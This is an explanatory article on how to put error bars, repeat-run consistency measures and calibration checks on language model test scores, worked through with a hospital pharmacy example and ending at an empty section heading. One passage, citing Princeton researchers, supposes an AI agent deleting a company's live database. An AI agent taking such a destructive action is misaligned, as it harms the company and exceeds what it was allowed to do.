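# Error bars and robustness measures for language model answers in high-stakes use

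## What a single test score does not tell you

People now ask large language models, which are computer programs that generate text, questions they used to ask a pharmacist, a lawyer or a regulator's help desk. Before they rely on the answers, they usually want to see an evaluation, which is a set of questions put to the model with a rule for scoring its answers. The result is often a single percentage. An error bar is a range around such a number that shows how far it may be from the value the evaluators were trying to find. Robustness measures show how often an individual answer stays the same when someone repeats or rewords the question.

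A calculator needs no robustness measure, since it returns the same product every time. A language model works differently.

### How a language model produces an answer

The model handles text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude, the company's family of models. Given a question, the model computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called softmax converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Software called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text. The model computes new probabilities for the longer text and the decoder picks again, so the answer grows one token at a time, as *From Tokens To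 Agents* (2026) describes.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service system chooses among four tokens, each standing for an action. The model gives them raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Softmax exponentiates each score, which turns 2.5 into about 12.18, and the four results add up to about 19.13. Dividing 12.18 by 19.13 gives the most likely action a probability of 63.7%, shown in the middle column of probabilities below.

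| Next action | Raw score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

A decoder can always choose the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, and the system then looks up the order every time. Or it can sample, using a pseudo-random number to choose each token with a chance equal to its probability. With sampling at temperature 1, the system does something other than look up the order in about 36 out of 100 runs, including about two in which it denies the customer's request.

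Temperature is the number by which the software divides the raw scores before applying softmax. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token and a high one spreads it out, but the raw scores stay the same. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) explains that temperature doesn't change what the model has learned, only how the decoder samples from the probabilities.

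One sampled token can matter a great deal, because every later token depends on it. Suppose a nurse asks whether a patient may take two drugs together, and the model's first token has a 70% chance of being "Yes" and a 30% chance of being "No". About three in ten nurses who ask this question will get an answer that begins with "No", and the explanation that follows will usually fit that opening. Many current models also generate reasoning before the visible answer, often without showing it to the user, and each token sampled in that reasoning can change the answer too.

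Many recent models no longer let an evaluator reduce variation between runs by setting the temperature to zero, which most software treats as greedy decoding. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any request that changes the temperature from its default, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced in October, can reject it too. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting, and requests for token probabilities, whenever the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in that guide, always reasons first. Anthropic also notes that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models, and Hydari and Iqbal trace such remaining differences to details of how providers run the computation.

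Even when evaluators can set the temperature, there is a good argument for leaving it alone. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it merely to get steadier scores, because doing so can change what is being tested. He imagines a true/false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions between one third and 1. With sampling, the expected score is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly on the questions it was more likely than not to get right and always fails the rest, so the expected score rises to 75% although the model's knowledge has not changed. An evaluator who wants to know what users will see should therefore test the system at the settings its users will have.

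### How answers become a score

To score answers, the evaluator needs a reference answer for each question and a rule for what counts as a match. The rule is trivial for multiple-choice questions. For free text, a person or another language model, called a model grader, has to compare the answer with the reference. The score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.

An example from hospital pharmacy shows the work involved. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested five language models on 91 prescribing errors that the researchers had placed in 40 invented patient cases from 16 medical specialties. A panel of experts annotated every case, and the researchers scored both the models and the pharmacists against the panel's consensus. They also generated each model response three times to check whether it was reproducible,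 which many evaluations don't do.

The format of a test can affect the score more than the choice of model does. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested models on three sets of medical exam questions, with and without the answer choices. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the choices to 50.9% without them. Every model scored lower, and the ranking changed. In practice, clinicians' questions don't come with four options that include the right answer, so the lower figure is probably the closer guide to real use, though it depends on a model grader and the higher figure does not. A percentage means little without a description of the questions, their format and the scoring rule. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) likewise recommends that evaluators of small language models report the whole procedure along with the score.

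In an invented example, a hospital pharmacy is considering system A, a product built on a language model, to answer staff questions about drug interactions (cases where one medicine changes the effect of another). The pharmacy tests it on 200 such questions. System A answers 172 correctly, a score of 86%.

Suppose the chief pharmacist now has to decide whether to buy it. She cannot tell from the score how much the 86% would have shifted with a different 200 questions, or whether a colleague who asks one of these questions next week will get the answer that the test recorded. She also cannot tell whether anything distinguishes the 28 wrong answers from the 172 right ones when they appear on the screen.

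### How precise the score is

Miller observes that evaluations are experiments, and he treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures this variation as the typical distance between an estimated score and the value it estimates.

A model that answers 80 of 100 history questions correctly might score 77%, 84% or 79% on other sets of 100 questions from the same syllabus. The standard error, which can be calculated from just the score and the number of questions, is 4 percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side, from 72% to 88%. With 10,000 questions and the same score, the standard error would be 0.4 points and the interval would run from about 79% to 81%.

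The 95% describes how often the method works. If a hundred teams each tested a model this way and calculated an interval, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true value they were meant to estimate, but no team could tell from its own data whether its interval did. The interval also accounts only for random variation from sampling. If the history questions were easier than the syllabus, or the answer key had mistakes in it, the interval would be centred on the wrong number.

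The "true value" depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes two meanings of accuracy that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected performance on exactly the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is its expected performance on the wider population of questions that the test represents. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider intervals because they must account for how the questions were selected, and NIST found that two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions without differing clearly in the wider population. The pharmacy needs generalized accuracy because next month's patients will arrive with combinations of drugs that were not among the 200.

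### Whether the same question gets the same answer

Even a very precise average can hide the fact that a model answers the same question correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, put each question to each model ten times. It reported both the share of all runs that gave a correct answer and the share of questions that the model got right in all ten runs, which is a form of strict accuracy. As an illustration, the paper mentions a model that scores 80% on the first measure and 50% on the second.

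Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each, getting 50 right every time and the other 50 right in six runs out of ten. Its average is 80%, but its strict accuracy, the share of questions it gets right in every run, is 50%. A second model that always gets the same 80 questions right and always fails the other 20 scores 80% on both measures. Its users could in time learn which topics to avoid. Users of the first model would find that, on half of their questions, a correct answer is a poor guide to whether the model will be correct the next time. If the evaluator runs the test only once, both models score about 80%, so the result doesn't distinguish them.

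NIST found a milder version of this contrast in real data. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently than on the logic task, and more of the variation was between questions.

Changes in wording raise the same difficulty, because few users will phrase a question the way the test did. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) concludes that accuracy on one fixed wording can hide unstable answers, and *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) shows that this can mislead a buyer. In 40 of 164 pairs of models with accuracies within three points of each other, the more accurate model was reliable across equivalent wordings on a smaller share of the questions. The difference was statistically significant in only 16 of those pairs,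 so the effect is real but not typical.

Two cautions apply to any measure of stability. First, answers with different wording often mean the same thing. In one medical case that *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes, ten runs produced ten different texts, but their average similarity in meaning was 0.98. Second, a stable answer may be wrong every time. Of the small models that *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested on clinical questions, Gemma 2 was the most consistent and the least accurate, answering between 33.0% and 43.5% correctly.

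Published medical evaluations do not always let a reader check how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) argues that choosing a model requires evidence of repeatability as well as accuracy, but lists as a limitation that it collected only one response per question from each generative model and so could not estimate this variation.

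### Whether the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong

Two systems can each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, yet one might attach a warning to 15 of its 20 wrong answers and to hardly any of its right ones, while the other presents all 100 in the same confident tone. A careful user would be far safer with the first. Accuracy does not measure calibration, which is whether stated confidence matches the share of correct answers, or abstention, which is whether the system declines to answer when it should.

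In comments to NIST in March 2026, researchers at Princeton University reported that most AI agents (systems that use a language model to carry out tasks) cannot distinguish the tasks they will complete correctly from those they will fail. Such agents cannot be relied on to call for help at the right moment. This failure can be especially awkward in pharmacy. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, which used the Chinese licensing examination for pharmacists, found the models' overall performance satisfactory. But several of the models invented drug names, dosages or adverse reactions in reply to obscure or detailed questions, and a reader cannot tell an invented dosage from a real one by looking at it.

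*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how language models interpret leases, treats the correctness of an answer, the evidence for it and the decision to answer as things that can fail independently. A system might state the right notice period but cite an irrelevant clause. It might also answer confidently when a lawyer would want to be told that the lease does not settle the matter.

### When an average is enough

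For much everyday use, these limits don't matter. Someone who asks for a packing list or a livelier opening to a speech can quickly see whether the result will do and ask again if it won't, so a mistake wastes only a few seconds. Over hundreds of such requests, the user's experience comes close to the average, which makes the model with the higher score a sensible choice.

A test score is an average over many questions, but a pharmacist with a dosing question sees one answer, for one patient, and may act on it within minutes. The same is true of a solicitor who must tell a client today whether a deadline has passed, or an official deciding whether a change to an approved medical device requires a new application. If the answer is wrong, they usually cannot tell, because they asked about something they did not know.

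Averages also give every mistake the same weight. The Princeton University researchers point out that an AI agent can fail by returning a result in the wrong format or by deleting a company's live database, and that standard accuracy counts both failures the same. In the pharmacy's test, missing a drug interaction that could stop a patient's heart would lower system A's score by half a percentage point, the same as a mistake about a mild stomach upset.

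The average still has one important use in such settings. A hospital that expects 10,000 questions a year can multiply that number by the error rate to estimate how many wrong answers its staff will receive, then compare the result with the error record of its pharmacists working unaided. The estimate is reasonable if the test questions resemble those the staff will ask. But the hospital still has to catch each error. If nothing indicates which answers are wrong, someone has to check them all, which takes up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

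## Why uncertainty is so rarely reported

The published evidence on systems like the one the chief pharmacist is considering includes plenty of scores but very few error bars.

### How often researchers report it

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that each introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, meaning a published test that other teams can run on their own models. Only 16.0% of them, or about 71, used an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test to compare their results. The 445 were drawn from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screen cut them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then checked those, kept 445 and recorded how each one had built and scored its test.

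The figure is less precise than its decimal place suggests. When the team had 46 of the papers reviewed twice, agreement across all the questions averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out tests that companies release outside conferences. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the low share doesn't mean all reported differences between models are noise. A 20-point lead on 1,000 questions is very unlikely to be luck even if no one calculated an interval, but a reader can't judge a lead of one or two points without one.

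Medical researchers have mostly measured accuracy. Bedi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, examined 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Of these, 95.4% assessed accuracy, while 1.2%, about six studies, assessed calibration or uncertainty. This count differs from the 16% because it covers only studies that looked at the model's own uncertainty, so a paper could put a confidence interval around its accuracy score and still not qualify. Bedi and colleagues also classified studies mainly from titles and abstracts, so they would have missed a calibration analysis that appeared only in the body of a paper. The true share is probably somewhat higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that few studies assess uncertainty.

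Newer reviews have checked whether researchers asked a question more than once. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, found that 56 of 246 radiology studies stated the number of attempts. Fifty-one had repeated their questions, and 28 of those, about one in nine of all the studies, analysed whether the answers agreed. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation* found that five of 43 studies described repeating the same or nearly the same query. Most of the 31 studies in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* asked each question once. Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, found that 143 of 247 studies measured accuracy but only 17 measured robustness, which included consistency.

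The radiology review and the one by Matsuoka and colleagues both stop around the start of 2025, so practice may have improved since. The radiology data show no sign of improvement, though. TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting checklist for medical studies of language models, came out in July 2024. The share of radiology studies that stated the number of attempts was 27.4% before that date and 18.0% afterwards. These figures are no evidence that checklists help, and they are only weak evidence against them, because the drop could be chance and many of the later studies must have been finished before their authors could have read the checklist.

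### What the developers of leading models publish

A hospital choosing a product is more likely to see a model's system card than a conference paper. A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran on it. In March 2025, the economist Ilan Strauss wrote in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* that system cards in general still lacked uncertainty intervals and measures of robustness.

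Some developers now run their tests several times. According to Digital Applied (2026), the scores on the June 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 are averages over five trials unless the card notes otherwise, with the model set to its maximum reasoning effort. Averaging makes a score steadier, but an average doesn't show how far apart the five trials were or how much the result would change with a different set of questions. It also applies only to the chosen settings. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, made two days after publication, changed the effort level reported as best on one test, Vending-Bench, from maximum to high.

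Digital Applied also reports that Fable 5 trails Claude Mythos 5 "by a hair" in the coding results. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later 5.1 versions, Fable and Mythos are two forms of one model with different levels of safeguards. Such a small gap might come from the safeguards or from chance, and a reader would need a confidence interval to tell.

Comparisons with rivals are shakier still, because the Fable 5 card takes competitors' figures from the competitors' own cards. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe finding two reports that gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on the same coding test. After an afternoon of reading, they knew that the two teams had used different software around the model, but they still could not decide which number to cite. They then audited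 twelve well-known benchmark papers and found that only two fully disclosed the settings under which the models had run. A single auditor did the scoring, so a second reader might reach a different count.

METR, an independent evaluator, does publish intervals. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Costa (2026) used these estimates and their intervals in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public evidence on AI progress in which METR supplied 52 of the 71 main quantitative results. He cautions that these 52 measurements are not independent checks, because they are built on the same tasks and their errors may be related.

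Intervals like these can also widen as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original time horizon mostly took people eight hours or less. Once a model completes nearly all of them, few are left to show where it starts to fail. The title of a recent report on METR's website describes the capabilities most relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". Evaluators can avoid disclosing this growing uncertainty by publishing only a score.

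### One employee's explanation

In October 2024 Strauss and the publisher Tim O'Reilly criticised OpenAI for assessing severe risks with single numbers and no intervals. They then asked Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, why the field so rarely reports intervals, and he posted the question on his blog in March 2025. Gelman replied that he didn't know enough about the field to say. He recommended that people repeat their work from different starting points, but warned that this captures only part of the uncertainty.

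Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, gave a more direct answer in a comment under the blog post. He saw no deep reason for the omission and attributed it to "a mix of bad historical convention and laziness" and to the need to write for a worldwide audience. "Internally we of course measure error bars," he added. This is one employee's comment, not a company statement. But if he is right, OpenAI already had the error bars, so neither cost nor ignorance of statistics can explain why it left them out.

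Writing for a wide audience seems a weak reason to leave out error bars. Newspapers print margins of error with opinion polls, and readers who don't care can skip them.

Convention is a more plausible explanation. Results tables in machine learning usually have one number per cell, with the highest in bold, and a new paper has to be comparable with older ones. But conventions can change. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) tracked a neighbouring field, which trains models on networks such as molecules or social connections. The share of papers in that field reporting standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary, rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there since. A paper counted if more than 30% of its results had a standard deviation, but the rise is too large to be explained by this generous threshold.

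Asking authors about error bars doesn't guarantee that they will include them. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) includes a completed conference checklist, which has a question about whether the paper reports error bars suitably. The authors answered that they had included error bars where these made sense and left them out where they didn't, or where they would clutter the plots. Clutter is a fair reason to simplify a crowded plot, but it wouldn't justify omitting error bars from a table, which has room for a plus-or-minus figure.

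### Cost and unfamiliar statistics

Repeating a test costs money, and for AI agents it can cost a lot. The full version of SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, has 2,294 tasks, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi put the cost of such agent tests at thousands of dollars per model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs from six systems, using 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per run. It found that a system's score from a single pass could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the case.

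Small improvements take especially many runs to confirm. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues for a 500-task version of SWE-bench. Detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of the whole test, or 4,500 task attempts, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts.

Cost is a good explanation for why agent tests leave out run-to-run variation. It does not explain why a team would leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which the team can estimate from a single run with a line of arithmetic. Cost only partly explains the omissions in the medical studies. Asking a chatbot 100 questions a second time costs little, but if doctors have to grade the free-text answers, a second round doubles their work.

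Teams that test on fewer tasks to save money have more reason to report an interval, because fewer tasks make it wider. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call such savings rational and object only when authors hide them.

Lack of statistical training probably matters more outside the large companies. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, surveyed the software that people use for small evaluations and found that almost none of it quantifies uncertainty. His own earlier tool, ChainForge, draws bar charts without error bars. He also argues that many researchers don't know which methods suit tests with fewer than 100 questions or scores from a model grader, and that published advice mostly assumes large benchmarks. Similarly, of the 82 studies in the radiology review that compared three or more readers, human or machine, only 11 used a statistical method designed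 for that many.

Still, any introductory statistics textbook covers the simplest standard error, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 review of the research, concludes that the necessary tools already exist but adoption is uneven. Unfamiliarity with the methods can explain a wrong interval, or a missing one in a complicated design, but it probably doesn't explain a missing interval for a score on 500 multiple-choice questions.

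### What an interval should cover

Another reason, according to Sanders, is that even the sample size can be ambiguous. He gave the example of a test on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with three topics, 150 questions, ten answers per question and one trained model.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 150 questions on three scientific topics, ten times each, and 75% of the 1,500 answers are right. If the evaluator treats all the answers as independent, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 77%. But if the model gives the same answer to a question all ten times, the nine repeats add no information. The evaluator then has only 150 independent observations, the standard error is 3.5 points, and the interval runs from about 68% to 82%. Most real cases fall in between. Someone who wanted to predict the model's performance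 on other sciences would have data on only three topics, and someone studying the training method would have data on only one trained model.

The evaluator has to say what the score is supposed to estimate before choosing among these numbers. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) makes this point for researchers who use language models to pick out relevant papers for a literature review. If the researchers test a model on a random subset of the abstracts to decide whether it can handle the rest, they need an interval. If the model has already sorted every abstract and they want to know only how it did on those, there is no sampling error to report.

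An interval for generalized accuracy on a benchmark usually assumes that the questions were drawn at random, but Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling for any of their questions. For the others, the interval depends on an assumption that researchers should at least state.

A narrow interval can also mislead. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, two widely used rankings of language models, do report intervals that account for the choice of test items. These intervals leave out variation from the wording of the prompt, the choice of model grader and the temperature. Adding questions doesn't reduce that variation, so a very large test can produce a tiny error bar around a score that would move several points with a different grader.

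These are good reasons to label an interval carefully but poor reasons to omit it, because a bare score has the same ambiguities and hides them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding test with 100 tasks and five runs of each, shows that the problem is manageable. It reports three kinds of uncertainty because they address different questions. One comes from scoring each of the five runs separately and measuring how much the totals vary, which shows how much the score would change if someone repeated the same 100 tasks. Another comes from repeatedly drawing new sets of tasks from the original 100 and recalculating the gap between two models, which shows whether the gap depends on a few tasks that happened to favor one model. Evaluators can use NIST's distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy to label such intervals.

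### Whether companies gain from leaving it out

A developer whose model scores 86% against a rival's 85% can announce that it leads. With a three-point interval on each score, it could announce only a tie. This gives developers a clear motive to leave intervals out, but there is little direct evidence that it drives their reporting decisions. Strauss makes the milder argument that companies have little incentive to develop testing standards, because these are close to a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. *EvalSafetyGap* summarises a review for the European Commission that also lists misaligned incentives among nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks.

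However, the 16% figure comes from peer-reviewed conference papers, and many of their authors have no model to sell, although they do have an incentive to report a clear winner because it makes for a better paper. Anthropic, which sells models, published Miller's guide to adding error bars. Commercial incentive probably explains why companies have been slow to change the convention better than it explains how the convention arose. Buyers could change that incentive by asking for intervals before they sign a contract.

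### What users see

A pharmacist using a finished product sees a few paragraphs of fluent text with no score at all, and a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one. The product usually discards the model's token probabilities before showing the answer.

Companies that build products on language models often cannot display the probabilities a model assigns to its words, because the provider does not make them available. This is the case with OpenAI's models when they reason before answering. Other controls differ between providers. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) tested eight model configurations through four providers' interfaces and had to use each provider's default sampling settings, because no temperature control worked the same way across all of them. To estimate uncertainty, a product builder may have to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers,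 paying for each one.

Without an indication of uncertainty, people tend to trust the answers too much. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues found that users overestimated how accurate a model's answers were. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the extra length did not improve the answers.

There are good arguments against printing a percentage next to each answer. A token probability describes the next piece of text, not the state of the patient. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". Pre-test probability is a doctor's estimate of how likely a disease is before any test result comes in. A model might split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction",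 which are the same diagnosis, and so appear unsure of a diagnosis it would give every time.

Asking the model to state its own confidence avoids that problem, but *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* cautions that each model expresses certainty in its own way, so 90% from one may not mean the same as 90% from another. In that study of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration because it was overconfident. A hospital that switched models might therefore have to reinterpret the confidence scores it displays.

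An inflated confidence figure may also do more harm than no figure. If a system showed "95% confident" beside answers that are right 70% of the time, a busy pharmacist might skip a check she would otherwise have made. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* presents confidence estimates as a possible way to reduce overreliance, but the models it tested, now old, were overconfident despite low accuracy. Newer models may do better, but few vendors could point to published evidence that theirs do, given that only a minority of the studies in *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, reported calibration.

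Until a vendor has checked its confidence numbers against real outcomes, it would do better to show users something it has measured. It could tell the pharmacist that the system correctly answered 31 of 40 test questions about this class of drug. That figure is still an average, and with only 40 questions it has a wide interval, but she would know where it came from and could decide how much checking the answer needs.

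## Putting an error bar on one score

The chief pharmacist has a score of 86% on 200 questions and wants to put a range around it. The arithmetic takes about a minute, but she first has to decide which true value the range should contain, because the same 200 results can justify a wide range for one purpose and a much narrower one for another.

### Choosing what to estimate

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formally define the two candidates, benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February as AI 800-3. The pharmacist could in principle find system A's benchmark accuracy by running these 200 questions thousands of times and averaging the scores. No number of runs would reveal its generalized accuracy, because the test leaves out most of the drug-interaction questions that the 200 represent.

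Suppose system A always gave the same answer to a given question. It would score 86% in every run, so its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 86% and need no error bar, but its generalized accuracy would still need one.

Few evaluators care only about benchmark accuracy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a driving test as an exception, since anyone can look up its questions beforehand. The same would be true of a hospital whose staff could only ask questions from a fixed list of 30. The pharmacy has no such list, so it needs generalized accuracy.

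The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the per-question results divided by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, it is valid for generalized accuracy. It is too large for benchmark accuracy because it includes uncertainty about which questions were chosen, and in that case the questions are fixed.

### Separating the two sources of variation

Let p be the chance that a system answers a particular question correctly in one run. It might be 0.99 for an easy question and 0.3 for a hard one. The average of p over the whole population of questions, written μ, is the generalized accuracy. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then the variance of one answer to one randomly chosen question (its average squared distance from μ) has two parts:

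variance of one answer = Var(p) + average of p(1 − p)

Var(p) measures question-sampling variation, which is how much the chance of success differs from question to question. The other term measures run-to-run variation. A question the system always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to this term, and a question with p = 0.5 adds the most, 0.25. Statisticians call this split the law of total variance, and both Miller and Wang build their methods on it.

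When every answer is either right or wrong, the sum simplifies to μ(1 − μ). Var(p) equals the average of p² minus μ², and the average of p(1 − p) equals μ minus the average of p², so the average of p² cancels when the two are added. An evaluator who runs a test once can therefore estimate the total variance from the score alone, but can't tell how much of it comes from each source.

Now suppose the test has n independent questions and the system answers each one K times. More questions reduce both parts, but more runs reduce only the run-to-run part:

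variance of the score = [Var(p) + average of p(1 − p) ÷ K] ÷ n

The standard error is the square root of this. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so Var(p) drops out.

The two invented models that both scored 80% on 100 questions show why the split matters. The steady one always gets the same 80 right, while the erratic one always gets 50 right and has a 60% chance of getting each of the other 50 right. The erratic model's p is 0.2 from its average of 0.8 on every question, so Var(p) is 0.04. Its p(1 − p) is 0 on half of the questions and 0.24 on the rest, which averages 0.12.

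| | Erratic model | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| Question-sampling part | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Run-to-run part | 0.12 | 0 |
| Total variance of one answer | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Standard error for generalized accuracy, one run | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Standard error for generalized accuracy, ten runs | 2.3 points | 4.0 points |
| Standard error for benchmark accuracy, one run | 3.5 points | 0 |
| Standard error for benchmark accuracy, ten runs | 1.1 points | 0 |

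Ten runs make the estimate of the erratic model's generalized accuracy considerably more precise. They don't improve the estimate for the steady model, because its answers never change.

### Why repeated answers don't count as new questions

Treating the 1,000 answers from ten runs as 1,000 separate questions would give both models a standard error of 1.3 points. That is too small for generalized accuracy, as in the earlier example of 150 science questions, and too large for benchmark accuracy, because it counts lasting differences in difficulty between questions as chance.

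To estimate generalized accuracy, the evaluator should average the scores of the ten answers to each question, giving each question one number between 0 and 1. The standard error is then the standard deviation of those 100 averages divided by the square root of 100.

To find the standard error of benchmark accuracy, the evaluator estimates p(1 − p) for each question from its K answers, multiplies it by K/(K − 1) to correct for having only a few answers, and averages the results over all questions. The evaluator then divides that average by the total number of answers and takes the square root. This requires at least two answers per question, since variation can't be estimated from a single answer.

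Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much pooling distorts the result. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems under each of two prompts, and an automatic judge tested every program. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about 2.05 times too narrow for its score on new problems and 1.96 times too wide for its score on these 99.

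Pooling gave such a wrong interval because the models were mostly consistent. On average, a model solved or failed a problem in all five runs for 79.7% of the problems, so the later runs rarely added information. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the correct interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model. These figures depend on the problems and on the fairly low temperature of 0.3 that the team set for most of the models, so an evaluator shouldn't use the factor of two as a correction for other tests.

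### The pharmacy's interval

The pharmacy ran its test once, so it can use the simple formula:

standard error = √[score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions]

Multiplying 0.86 by 0.14 gives 0.1204. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives 0.0245, or about 2.5 percentage points. For a 95% confidence interval, the pharmacist multiplies 0.0245 by 1.96, which gives 4.8 points, so the interval runs from about 81% to 91%. If the hospital expects 10,000 questions a year, it should plan for about 900 to 1,900 wrong answers.

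A chart might show her a narrower range, because many developers draw bars that extend only one standard error in each direction, which here would run from 83.5% to 88.5%. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out that such a bar has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, although readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. Often the chart has no label explaining what the bars mean. Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses under the score, along with the number of questions, which lets a reader calculate the 95% interval.

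### Several questions about one patient

The formula assumes the questions are independent. Suppose instead that the pharmacy wrote 50 patient cases and asked four questions about each. If system A overlooks a patient's kidney disease, it may well get all four answers wrong for the same reason.

The within-case correlation, also called the intraclass correlation, measures how similar results from the same case are. At 0, two answers about one patient are no more alike than answers about different patients, so the pharmacy has 200 independent results. At 1, the system gets either all four answers about a patient right or all four wrong, so the pharmacy has only 50 independent results.

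Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains how to adjust for values in between. The variance grows by a factor that survey researchers call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + correlation × (questions per case − 1)

With a correlation of 0.4 and four questions per case, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 2.2, about 1.48, from 2.5 points to 3.6. The interval then runs from about 79% to 93%. The 200 questions provide only as much information as about 91 independent ones (200 ÷ 2.2).

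The same formula explains the error from pooling repeated runs, because five answers to one question are also a group of related results. Zhou and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.744 between runs of the same problem. For five runs, the design effect is 1 + 0.744 × 4, and its square root is 1.99, close to the 2.05 they measured.

In practice the evaluator doesn't know the correlation in advance, so Miller gives a formula that uses the results directly. For every pair of questions about the same patient, the evaluator subtracts the overall score from each result and multiplies the two differences. The product is positive if both answers were right or both wrong, and negative if only one was right. The evaluator then sums the products, counting each pair twice, divides by the square of the number of questions, and adds the square of the ordinary standard error. The square root of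 that total is the clustered standard error.

The adjustment can be large in real tests. Miller calculated standard errors with and without it for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34, a ratio of 3.05. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which presents each of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

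An evaluator has to decide what counts as a group, which isn't always obvious from the dataset. Questions may share a patient, a drug, a guideline or a template in which the author changed only the dose. The easiest way to decide is to consider how someone would write a new version of the test. If the author would pick new patients and then write four questions about each, the patients are the groups.

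### Modelling how hard each question is

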